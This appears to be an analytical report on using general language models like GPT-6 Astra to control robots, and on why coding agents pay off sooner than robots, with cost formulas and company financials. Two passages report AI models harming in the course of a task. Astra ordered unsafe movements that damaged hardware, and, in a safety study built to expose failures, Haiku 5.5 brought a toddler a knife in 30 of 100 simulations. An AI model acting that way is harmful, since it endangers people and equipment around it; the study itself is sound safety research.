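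Between July and October 2026, the best average score in this test doubled about every 54 days. Four months is a short period for a trend, and the score can double only once more because it can't exceed 100%. Speed and cost, which don't have that ceiling, also improved. The fastest model completed parts of tasks 4.4 times as quickly as the fastest in July, and the lowest cost per part fell by a factor of 6.2.

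In other tests on real robots, success also depended on the task. Zhou and colleagues report 40% success overall, with reliable picking and placing but complete failure on some tasks that needed exact alignment. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark that ran the same 16 tasks in simulation and on hardware, three times each. Astra succeeded in 12 of 15 hardware trials on the simplest tasks, and the number of successes was the same in simulation and on hardware for 10 of the 16 tasks. Simulated scores therefore carry over to hardware to some extent. Hardware tests also risk breaking equipment, and Zhang and colleagues stopped theirs after Astra repeatedly ordered unsafe movements and caused damage.

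### Examples, skills and a second model

Several teams have tried to improve on direct control by giving the model more help. One method is in-context learning, in which the model learns from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. *RoboICL* (2026) combines demonstrations with a memory of earlier interaction. It also tests a classifier called Jev, which can allow steps to be reused without a call to Astra for each one. On a pick-up task with five layouts, this cut the calls to Astra from 116 to 60, and successes rose from four to five. On a block-alignment task, it cut the calls by a third, but successes fell from three to two. With five trials per condition, the reduction in calls is much clearer than any effect on success.

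Demonstrations don't always help Astra. When Zhang and colleagues gave it one from a different layout of the same task, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9%, and to 12.9% when the demonstration was in words. They suggest that Astra may have copied positions that were wrong for the new scene. The joint team had Astra study a set of demonstrations beforehand and write its own notes, reference movements and small programs, which raised its success rate from 70.8% to 90.8% on four tasks for a simulated humanoid. The benefit shrank as the test tasks became less like the demonstrations, a weakness that specialised robot models share.

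Another design gives the language model a library of skills, as SayCan did. This design has done poorly with Astra so far. In Toloka's easier test, with one object and one container, Astra chose from ready-made movements and succeeded 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that named operations scored 34.6 on RoboDojo, compared with 38.0 for plain coordinates. A fixed skill saves the model some work but prevents it from adjusting the movement to the object.

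Humanoids need more than one control system, because a robot that waits for instructions about its balance will fall over. The joint team had Astra direct a humanoid's task while a fast controller moved its legs. In *LIVIN* (2026), which tests a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in copies of lived-in homes, Astra succeeded in 61.9% of trials with jointed objects but only 24.4% of trials that required grasping and placing.

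Astra can also supervise a VLA. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports two versions of this from the joint team's study. In the first, Astra set intermediate goals and the VLA carried them out, with 5.83% success. In the second, the VLA proposed four possible actions and Astra reviewed them before the robot moved, which raised success to 25.83% without new robot data or training. The VLA could evidently produce better actions than the ones it used, and Astra could pick them out. But this makes the robot wait for Astra again. In Nvidia's tests of a similar arrangement, one attempt used about 11 million tokens and cost $17.72. Astra can review longer stretches of movement to save money, but mistakes then continue longer before it checks them.

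A language model can also write software that controls the robot's movements, instead of controlling them itself. The model's slowness then matters much less, because the software runs without it. Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.7 repeat robot-dog programming tasks that its employees had done less than a year earlier. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that the model worked about 20 times faster than the fastest human team, without human help. The previous year's model had struggled even to connect to the robot.

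### Delay, price, touch and the network

While Astra spends 18.56 seconds on a decision, a parcel on a hypothetical conveyor moving at 10 cm a second would travel nearly 2 metres. This problem doesn't show up in tests where the scene is static or the simulator pauses while the model reasons. One hobbyist had Astra send joint commands to a simulated four-legged robot 50 times per simulated second. Five seconds of walking took 250 inferences, and the simulation had to pause for each one. The joint team built a test in which the scene keeps changing while Astra reasons, and found that its images could be out of date before it acted on them.

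The delays add up even when nothing is moving. In *RoboICL*'s tests, a call to Astra took between 36 and 52 seconds on average, depending on the task. Huxiu reports that one attempt to put a pen in a holder took more than four hours and cost $55. Xu Huazhe, a roboticist at Tsinghua University, told Huxiu that Astra reasons for about as long over easy movements as over hard ones. If so, reasoning less about easy movements would save a lot of time. Faster output also helps. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 produces output up to 30% faster than its predecessor, and customers can pay double for a mode that is up to 2.5 times faster again.

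The price is high because the harness sends the model its history again at every decision. Wang and colleagues put the cost of one RoboDojo attempt at $4.94 with their basic harness and $12.53 with the full one, even assuming the lowest rate for repeated text. Failed attempts cost money too:

*cost per finished task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate*

A finished task costs about $16 with the basic harness, which succeeded 31.0% of the time, and about $29 with the full harness, which succeeded more often. Toloka's simpler job costs about $5.60. A person could do most of these tasks in seconds or a few minutes. There is still waste to remove. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports a 14% higher success rate with 65% fewer tokens.

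Fine contact is a separate problem, since a model can identify exactly where a puzzle piece belongs and still push it at the wrong angle. *VICTR* (2026) reports a pilot with real robot arms in which Astra submitted movements lasting one to three seconds, and a separate program carried them out smoothly. The paper concludes that Astra was a capable planner but that robot-specific models were still better at the physical work.

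Some of the trouble with contact comes from missing sensors. Researchers at Tsinghua University gave Astra a few demonstrations and pictures of the pressure on the gripper's fingers. According to Huxiu, average success on a benchmark of touch-based tasks rose from 76.3% with cameras alone to 93.8%, and success at pulling out a key rose from 30% to 90%. When the key jammed, Astra could detect from the pressure which way it was stuck.

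Astra is also far too large to run on a robot, so every decision depends on an internet connection. If the connection drops while a robot is carrying a pan of hot oil, the robot has to do something safe without the model's help, whereas a chatbot would just stop replying.

A model that behaves safely in text may not behave safely in a robot either. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five Claude models in control of a simulated robot in everyday situations. The models nearly always responded well when the situation was described in writing, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled the robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The team designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the rate doesn't predict how often this would happen in a real home.

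### One model or a local controller as well?

Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams it was "totally possible" for one large model to do both the reasoning and the movements well. Huxiu quotes Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, as predicting that GPT-7 might solve the whole problem of robot intelligence in 2027. Their case rests on how quickly general models have improved. As recently as July 2026, an Anthropic study found that general models completed at most 5.5% of the tasks in a simulated benchmark. Neither Astra nor its rivals had specialised in physical work, so training aimed at contact and speed might improve them further.

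Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, expects robots to keep a small local model, because Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and the connection may fail. Chen Boyuan, founder of the robotics company 逆矩阵科技, came to a similar view after using GPT-6 to pick up a cup, which could take 40 minutes to an hour. Chen argues that physical AI needs its own foundation model. Other researchers are divided. Of more than 100 asked at the robotics conference IROS in the autumn, about a third said that robotics research was over, but the largest group regarded large models as a tool.

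The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In nearly all the tests of direct control, conventional software already turned Astra's targets into joint movements, so even the "one model" design relies on a local layer of software. The sides differ mainly over how much that layer has to learn. Geometry is enough for moving a block across a table, but keeping balance or catching something that slips requires responses many times a second. A more intelligent model in a data centre doesn't remove the delay or the risk of losing the connection. A local controller therefore looks likely to remain for these tasks, while the general model takes over more of the decisions that can wait a few seconds. Jia Peng, a co-founder of the robotics company 至简动力, thinks robots will take three to five years to become productive in the way that Claude Code is.

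### OpenAI's three decisions about robotics

In 2018 OpenAI presented Dactyl, a system that turned objects in a robot hand, and it later taught the hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. It closed the robotics team in 2020 and put its effort into language models. According to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026), co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later said the reasons included the shortage of robot data and a more efficient path to human-like AI.

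In 2024 OpenAI formed a new robotics team and partnered with Figure to develop models for humanoids. Figure built its own models instead, and the partnership ended in February 2025. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers still thought the best approach was to build on models such as its video generator, Sora. World action models are based on a similar idea.

On 13 November 2026, Shao reported that OpenAI had dissolved its separate robotics team. The researchers joined the main research group, and the hardware and applied staff joined the product division. OpenAI explained that its general models, including Astra, had turned out to be directly usable for robotics. Guanya Shi, who teaches robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, took this as a sign that OpenAI no longer saw robotics as a special problem.

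The reorganisation is good evidence of what OpenAI now believes, because the company had tried the alternatives and had access to its own unreleased models. It is weaker evidence that the belief is correct. OpenAI was also under pressure to cut costs and drop side projects, and had already abandoned Sora. It has not given up on robot bodies, since it plans to show a humanoid in 2027. The researchers could still collect robot data in their new group and use it to help train a general model.

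### Must robots collect an internet's worth of data?

Goldberg's 100,000-year gap assumes that a robot model needs about as much robot data as a language model needs text. Astra's results are strong evidence against this. A model that the testers had not trained on any robot data outperformed 40 models built for robots, including π0.5. OpenAI may have included some robot data in the model's original training, but it could hardly have included as much as there is text on the internet. Knowledge of objects, space and instructions evidently transfers from text, pictures and computer work to robot arms.

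Robot data is still scarce for a narrower set of skills. Specialised models inserted test tubes in up to 59% of RoboDojo trials, while Astra never did. They also react much faster than Astra, despite its knowledge from the internet. Robot recordings are still the obvious way to teach these skills, but a modest amount may be enough if a general model handles the rest. GR00T 2, for example, needed only minutes of new robot data per task, though it had already trained on thousands of hours.

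General models can also help produce the data. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to create simulations and training examples. Huxiu describes a student who gave Astra a single instruction, after which it worked in a simulator for a day and a half and trained a controller that made a robot hand spin a pen. Using Astra to label existing recordings is still expensive. Nvidia calculated that labelling one hour of robot video with Astra at its highest reasoning setting costs about $88.50, nearly as much as the $100 assumed earlier for an hour of teleoperation.

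## Why language-model agents earn money sooner

In Toloka's tests, GPT-6 Astra cost about $5 per attempt to put an object in a container with a robot arm. A person needs perhaps five seconds to do this, which is worth about 3 cents at an assumed wage of $25 an hour. If the same $5 pays for Astra to repair a software fault that would take a programmer an hour, the repair is worth many times its cost. Computer work is also easier to give to a machine that still makes many mistakes.

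### The advantages of working on a computer

Once a developer has trained a model, supplying it to another customer costs almost nothing, and the customer can open an account and start the same day. Shao notes that the same frontier models now power specialised tools for programmers, lawyers and financial firms. Copying a robot foundation model costs just as little, but the copy can't do any work until somebody has built, delivered and installed a robot.

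An agent's customers already own the equipment it needs. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, reads a user's files, moves between applications and carries out tasks with several steps. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to the company's prospectus, Cowork spread faster after its January 2026 preview than Claude Code had at the same stage. Offices already had computers and files for their own staff, so nobody had to rearrange the workplace. Robots usually need more preparation. Generalist, for example, reconstructs each customer's job.

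Most mistakes on a computer can be undone, especially in programming. Software teams had protected themselves against one another's errors long before agents arrived, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A developer works on a branch, a separate copy of the code.
2. The developer saves each group of related changes as a commit, which anyone on the team can reverse later.
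3. When the work is finished, the developer submits a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the main version.
4. Colleagues inspect the proposal, ask for corrections if necessary, and then merge it.

A coding agent can submit its changes as a pull request, as a programmer does. If the work is poor, a colleague rejects it and the product stays as it was. The failure wastes some computing and some of the reviewer's time. Mistakes in other computer work are harder to undo, since an agent can't take back an email or a payment, and deleted records are gone unless someone kept a backup. A business can require a person's approval for these few actions and leave the rest to the agent.

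A computer can also check much of the work. A software test runs code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. For example, if a program is supposed to add 20% tax to a price, a test can enter $50 and check that the program returns $60. An agent can run hundreds of such tests, see which failed and try again before a person looks at the code. Developers can use the same tests to score a model's attempts in reinforcement learning. However, tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and no such test exists for a legal opinion or a marketing plan.

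Spending is consistent with this advantage. Rijo reports that people who use Anthropic's enterprise product for work other than programming spend less than $75 a month on average, although 11,900 customers each spend more than $100,000 a year. Programmers also started using agents earlier than other office workers, so easy checking may explain only part of the difference.

Finally, using an agent produces feedback almost at once. A faulty command returns an error message within seconds, and a rejected pull request shows what the customer didn't want. The developer can run a thousand attempts in parallel, and nobody has to reset physical objects between them. After correcting a fault, the developer can update the model on its servers and give every customer the new version the same day.

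### What an accepted task costs

All these advantages reduce the cost of failure. To see how much this matters, we can extend the calculation used earlier for Astra's robot tasks by adding the time a person spends checking each result:

*cost per accepted task = (cost of an attempt + cost of review) ÷ success rate*

Suppose a task takes a programmer three hours and is worth $300. An agent's attempt costs $10 in computing, a colleague spends a quarter of an hour reviewing it at $100 an hour, and 46% of attempts succeed:

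*($10 + $25) ÷ 0.46 ≈ $76*

The business pays for an average of 2.2 attempts and reviews, and still saves $224. An employee who failed this often would be too expensive, because each failure would cost $300 in wages. Each of the agent's failures costs $35, so it breaks even at a success rate of only 12%.

The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. In practice, an agent often fails because the task is too hard for it, so it will probably fail again. A more cautious business could allow one attempt and give every failed task to the programmer. The average cost would then be $35 + 0.54 × $300 = $197, still about a third less than the programmer's $300.

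A more important assumption is that failures do no damage. This holds if the agent works on a branch and the reviewer catches every error. If each failure also causes damage worth *D*, the cost per accepted task becomes

*($35 + 0.54 × D) ÷ 0.46*

This reaches $300 when *D* is about $191. A robot could do that much damage by dropping one laptop.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the research tasks OpenAI's own staff gave them that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, without human intervention. The rate in March was 23%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same period, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

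OpenAI's researchers know agents unusually well and choose which tasks to give them, so another company might see a lower success rate. An agent can still save time if it needs a hint, though. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI. The cost of a task should include this help and the final review.

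Success also depends on the task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Code can be hard to write even though it is easier to test than most work. The table shows how these rates and other changes would affect the invented example.

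| What changes | Cost per accepted task |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $76 |
| Success rate of 23%, as in March | $152 |
| Success rate of 25%, as for code that runs models | $140 |
| Success rate of 79%, as for monitoring training | $44 |
| Attempt costs 40% less | $67 |
| Review takes an hour instead of 15 minutes | $239 |

In its prospectus, Anthropic claims that Claude Opus 5.5 costs 40% less per task than Opus 5. The same cut saves only $9 in the example, because most of the money goes on review. Longer reviews could use up most of the savings, so automatic tests may be worth more to a customer than a cheaper model.

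Heavy use can also cost far more than $10 at a time. OpenAI says the median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen gives $23,000 for the heaviest users. If an hour of work is worth $100, the median researcher's agents would have to save 24 hours of work a day to be worth the list price. OpenAI presumably pays less than that to run its own models.

### Revenue, losses and the cost of training

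Anthropic published its third-quarter results on 2 November 2026 in an amended prospectus, and OpenAI gave its figures to investors eight days later. The Anthropic figures below come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and the OpenAI figures come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
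|---|---|---|
| Revenue, April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, July to September | 15% | −109% |
| Adjusted operating result, July to September | about $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |

Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. It also exceeded the $16.3 billion that *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports for the whole first half of 2026, based on the original prospectus. Dina warns that Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. Anthropic includes everything its cloud partners sell for it, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, so part of Anthropic's lead comes from this difference in accounting.

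Estimates of how much of this revenue comes from coding are rough. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies share 70% of what businesses spend on AI for programming, or about $24 billion. An outside tracker put Claude Code's annualised revenue (what it would earn in a year if sales continued at their current rate) at $15.1 billion on 10 August, although its growth had slowed sharply, according to *退訂潮？Claude Code增速自逾600%驟降至5.2% 後續留存率才是關鍵* (鉅亨網, 2026). Anthropic's total annualised revenue was $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). On these figures, Claude Code would account for about 23% of the total.

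The full share of coding and agents is probably higher, because other companies also build agents on Anthropic's models. They pay through its API, which lets outside software use a model. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that usage-based API sales make up 75–85% of Anthropic's annualised revenue (许, *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元*), though not all of those sales are for agents. OpenAI's president said in November that business customers now bring in more than half of its revenue, after that part of the company doubled in the third quarter. This business revenue includes ordinary chatbot subscriptions as well as agents.

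OpenAI's loss looks even larger with all its costs included. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the $10.9 billion leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares. A company can lose this much and still make money on each task, because the costs of training don't depend on how many tasks its customers run:

*operating profit = number of tasks × (price − running cost) − fixed costs*

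The running cost is mostly computing. 新浪网's *Anthropic单季营收115亿美元利润转正，毛利率超70%靠什么实现？* (2026) reports that the gross margin on Anthropic's models, the share of the price left after paying to run them, rose from 38% to more than 70% by the second quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates a margin above 80% on Anthropic's API. At 70%, an attempt priced at $10 costs $3 to run and leaves $7 towards fixed costs. If a model cost $1 billion to train (an invented figure), about 143 million such attempts would cover that cost, and every later attempt would add to profit.

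Training is a recurring fixed cost, because rivals release better models every few months and a laboratory that stopped training would soon lose its customers. Anthropic's results are therefore better evidence than its gross margin that agents can cover their costs. Its adjusted profit leaves out only share-based pay and charitable charges, so sales covered training as well as running costs. With those items included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before.

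Anthropic blames its third-quarter operating loss mainly on about $5 billion of computing that it bought at short notice (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Running software at this scale takes chips and data centres that are in short supply, even though copying it may be free. The company also cites $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

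OpenAI's loss includes training and the cost of serving people who use ChatGPT without paying, so it doesn't show that its agents lose money on each task. It does show that a business as a whole can lose money despite large revenue. Price competition may also prevent the laboratories from keeping the value they create. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Its customers kept that money, so the economy still benefited.

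### More code than finished software

Customers may also be paying for activity that produces little value. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, which avoided using people who might already have been using AI privately as the comparison group.

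Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The effect was much smaller further along the path from code to product:

| What the team counted | Level after adopting all three types of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
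| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and that work, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage, with equal weights chosen for illustration, their kind of model gives

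*output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)*

If code and human work both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it only to 1.26. To get more, the team would need more reviewers, or agents that could do some of the reviewing.

More releases don't necessarily mean more use, either. The same team tracked four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps grew after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. A larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, where agents may be more useful.

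He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company of this kind, which sells software to businesses. In June 2025 its technology chief told developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In the tenth month after the order, output per developer was nearly double its earlier level. The share of changes later reversed did not rise, nor did the number of later fixes. The new pull requests were also larger and contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes, so developers had not just cut the same work into smaller pieces.

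The doubling is more certain than its cause, because the company didn't assign AI tools at random. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and found a rise of about 12% at first, growing to about 50% as the developer used AI more. They regard these effects as an upper bound for the industry, because the company paid for unlimited use and encouraged experiments. The gains were mostly in newer projects, with very little in old ones.

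Randomised trials give stronger evidence of cause and effect, but they tested older tools. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three trials with 4,867 developers and found that access to code completion raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The standard error is 10 percentage points, so the true effect could easily be half as large. Another trial, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that experienced developers were 19% less productive with early agents.

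The two large studies of agents agree more closely than their headlines suggest. He and colleagues counted pull requests, which more than doubled in both studies. They didn't measure what customers gained from the extra changes, and in the GitHub study pull requests rose 150% while releases rose only 30%. OpenAI's research has a similar gap between activity and results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that running agents 3.1 times as much need not produce 3.1 times as much science, and says the company has offered no evidence that it does.

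The steady reversal rate is also weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because a team reverses only the changes it notices are faulty. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated reviews came to cover more changes than human reviews, and people increasingly approved code without comment. Quick approval lowers the $25 spent on review in the earlier example, but it also makes faults more likely to reach customers, and undoing them then costs much more than rejecting a pull request.

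## What an hour of robot work costs

A robot's owner has to buy and maintain the machine and pay someone to help when it gets stuck. To compare a robot with a worker, we can calculate the cost of a human-equivalent hour, which is the amount of acceptable work a person does in one hour.

### The cost of a human-equivalent hour

Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and runs for 5,000 hours a year (about 14 hours a day) for three years. It takes up 20% of the time of a supervisor who costs $30 an hour. With invented but plausible figures for the other costs, each hour of running costs $16.67:

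| Cost | Calculation | Per hour of running |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $100,000 ÷ 15,000 hours | $6.67 |
| Maintenance | $15,000 a year ÷ 5,000 hours | $3.00 |
| Energy and computing | | $1.00 |
| Supervision | 20% × $30 | $6.00 |
| Total | | $16.67 |

The robot works at a quarter of human speed and succeeds 95% of the time, so it does less than a quarter of an hour's human work in each hour. As with an agent's cost per accepted task, we divide the cost by what the robot actually gets done:

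*cost of a human-equivalent hour = cost per hour of running ÷ (relative speed × success rate)*

*$16.67 ÷ (0.25 × 0.95) ≈ $70*

That is nearly three times the $25 an hour assumed earlier for a person. The robot needs 4.2 hours to do what a person does in one, and it takes up a fifth of the supervisor's time throughout, so the supervisor spends about 50 minutes helping with work that a person could do alone in 60. Even if the robot were free and needed no maintenance, a human-equivalent hour would cost $29.

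The table shows the effect of other changes to the example.

| What changes | Cost of a human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $70 |
| Success rate of 99.99% | $67 |
| 7,000 hours a year | $59 |
| Supervision cut to 5% | $51 |
| Price and maintenance halved | $50 |
| Speed raised to 80% of a person's | $22 |
| Speed raised to 80% and supervision cut to 5% | $16 |

Speed makes the biggest difference because a slower robot spreads every hourly cost, including supervision, over less work. With 20% supervision, the robot matches the $25 worker on cost at about 70% of human speed. With 5% supervision, it matches the worker at about half of human speed.

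Near-perfect reliability saves just $3 here, because the formula includes only the time lost to failures. In practice, a more reliable robot also needs less supervision and breaks fewer things, and small errors matter more when a job has many steps.

### Do long hours make up for slow robots?

Rivière and Denain argue that slowness is not the main obstacle to deployment. They found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but they say that working 20 hours a day makes up for this.

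This is roughly right for output. A robot that works 20 hours a day for 350 days works 7,000 hours a year. At a quarter of human speed and 95% success, it does about 1,660 hours of human work, nearly a full-time job.

A human-equivalent hour still costs $59 when the robot works 7,000 hours a year. The extra hours spread the purchase price and maintenance over more work, but each hour takes as much energy and supervision as before. If the robot wears out after 15,000 hours of use, however few years that takes, working longer days doesn't reduce the purchase cost per hour either, and a human-equivalent hour costs $67. Across Rivière and Denain's range of speeds, with 7,000 hours a year for three years, the cost runs from $44 for a robot three times slower than a person to $146 for one ten times slower.

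Running a robot for longer hours also can't help when other work has to wait for it. Huxiu reports that loading parts on a BMW production line has a 37-second cycle. If a person needs all of that time, a robot working at a quarter of the speed takes almost two and a half minutes. To keep up, the factory would need four robots working in parallel and space for all of them. GPT-6 Astra takes 18.56 seconds per decision, so it couldn't finish two decisions in one cycle.

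The argument works better in homes. Rivière and Denain note that a robot that takes half an hour to fold the laundry still saves its owner time, and that one working in an empty house could be five times slower than a person and keep its value. The home robot NEO, from 1X, rents for $500 a month. If it worked eight hours a day at a fifth of human speed, with 95% success, the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost about $11. But if a remote operator on $30 an hour had to help for 20% of the time, the cost would rise to about $43, so a slow robot is affordable mainly when it can work alone.

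Rivière and Denain are right to put transfer to new objects and places first, since speed doesn't matter if the robot can't do the job. Once it can, speed affects whether the robot is worth its cost more than any other single factor in the example.

### Prices, working life and rescues

Robot prices vary widely. Most of the prices below come from Rivière and Denain. The robot dog's price comes from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), and the Anvil arm's price comes from Asplund's interview *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots*.

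| Robot | Price |
|---|---|
| Entry-level robot dog | about $1,600 |
| Anvil Robotics arm | about $5,000 |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | $13,500 |
| 1X NEO home humanoid | $20,000, or $500 a month |
| Galaxea R1 Lite | $40,000 |
| Figure humanoid | $130,000 |
| Boston Dynamics Stretch | $300,000–500,000 (estimate) |

The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. 郑 (2026), in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*, puts the company's gross margin on humanoids in 2025 at 63%, so a $25,000 robot costs a little over $9,000 to make, which leaves room for more price cuts.

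Cheaper hardware lowers the hourly cost less than one might expect. If the robot in the example cost $25,000 and maintenance fell in proportion, a human-equivalent hour would still cost about $40, almost two thirds of it for supervision. If Unitree sold the robot at manufacturing cost, the hour would still cost about $33. But raising the $25,000 robot's speed to 80% and cutting supervision to 5% would lower the hourly cost to about $6.50.

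How long robots last is harder to establish, because few modern humanoids have been working for long. Unitree acknowledges in the May 2026 version of its prospectus that general-purpose robots have yet to be proven durable on a large scale. If the $100,000 robot lasted 18 months instead of three years, its hourly cost would rise from $70 to $98, and if it lasted six years, the cost would fall to $56. Renting a NEO for 40 months would cost as much as buying one. Unless 1X is prepared to lose money on rentals, it must expect the robot to last longer than that or to cost much less than $20,000 to make.

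Batteries limit how long mobile robots can work each day. Rivière and Denain report that the best four-legged robots run for two hours on a charge, while wheeled ones run for 10 to 20 hours. For humanoids, Live in the Future's *The World's Most Profitable Humanoid Robot Company Makes 60% of Its Money* gives four to eight hours and assumes six productive hours a day. Over 300 days, that is 1,800 hours a year, which would double the cost in the example to over $140. Quick battery changes would avoid much of this, and an arm fixed to a bench can run on mains power.

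Live in the Future also estimates how long it would take to recover the price of a $25,000 humanoid that replaces a Chinese factory worker who costs $19,000 a year. It would take 16 months if the robot worked the same hours as the person, or 21 to 27 months if it worked six productive hours a day. Both estimates assume that the robot works as fast as the person. At a quarter of that speed, recovering the price would take more than five years even with the same hours, and many robots may not last that long.

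Supervision depends on how often the robot needs help and how long each rescue takes:

*supervision share = interventions per hour × minutes per intervention ÷ 60*

Four interventions an hour at three minutes each take up 20% of a supervisor's time, as in the example, and one takes up 5%. A supervisor with five robots needing 20% each would be fully occupied, and when two got stuck at once, one would have to wait. A sensible employer would assign fewer robots to each supervisor and pay for some idle time, so the real cost of staff is somewhat higher.

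Published intervention rates are rare, but two cases suggest how much they vary. DYNA's 24-hour napkin-folding run needed no human help and worked at about 60% of human speed. With the example's other costs and no supervisor, a human-equivalent hour of napkin folding would cost about $18. Loki Robotics' cleaning robot has worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, but many unusual situations required a remote operator. The robot takes about ten times as long as a person to take out the trash. At that speed and with 20% supervision, a human-equivalent hour would cost about $175.

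The example's $1 an hour for energy and computing assumes a small model running on or near the robot. It wouldn't cover Astra, which costs about $5 per short attempt.

### Installation and damage

The formula leaves out the work of preparing a robot for a particular customer. Mike Xia, who runs Anvil Robotics, told Asplund that some teams had four or five engineers spend five or six months just assembling a system that could record data and start training a model. Anvil sells kits that shorten this stage, so Xia has a reason to stress how hard it is. After that, somebody has to connect the robot to the customer's systems. In a warehouse, that means finding out which goods move where and how many people and workstations are involved.

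A co-founder of DYNA describes similar work in an essay written after a year of installing the company's first model. RoboHorizon's *The Robotics Bubble Isn't Demos, It's the Deployment Nightmare* summarises the essay, which lists inspecting the site, defining the task, recording data, finding faults remotely and updating the software. The co-founder judges progress by whether each installation goes faster than the last. Installation is a fixed cost, so it adds least to the hourly cost when many robots do the same job for years.

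The cost of damage rises with every failure. A badly folded towel takes a few seconds to refold, but a scratched car door has to be repaired, and a robot that blocks an assembly line holds up everyone on it. A 95% success rate can therefore be good enough in a laundry but too expensive in a car factory. Xia thinks production work will require 99.99%, compared with the 80–95% that current models achieve.

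### What successful robots have in common

Several kinds of autonomous robot already seem to be worth their cost, and the best-known ones are fast enough. Amazon's Vulcan handles each item at close to human speed and, because it takes no breaks, handles more items than a person over a long period. Stretch appears to unload boxes faster than people.

Stretch's high price makes it a useful test of the formula. Suppose it costs $400,000, needs maintenance worth 15% of that each year and takes up 5% of a supervisor's time. If it lasts three years and succeeds 99% of the time, it has to work about 1.4 times as fast as a person to cost no more than a person paid $30 an hour. If it lasts six years, human speed is enough. An expensive robot can therefore be worth buying if it is fast and durable and needs little help.

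Podcast Pipeline's *Robotics levels of autonomy* (2025) summarises the research firm SemiAnalysis's comparison of two warehouse jobs. In parcel picking, ten robots do the work of 23 people, and the cost per pick falls below that of a worker after about a year. In picking varied goods for online orders, 11 robots do the work of nine people, and recovering the investment takes three and a half years. The wider range of goods thus cuts each robot's output from that of 2.3 workers to that of 0.8.

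Robotaxis also work at full speed, since they travel with the rest of the traffic. They earn fares, but an operator can earn fares without covering the cost of its vehicles, remote staff and years of development. As the DYNA co-founder points out, a car is also useful before anyone automates it. Robotaxi companies can therefore build on an existing industry, while a humanoid that can't do anything useful has no ordinary buyers.

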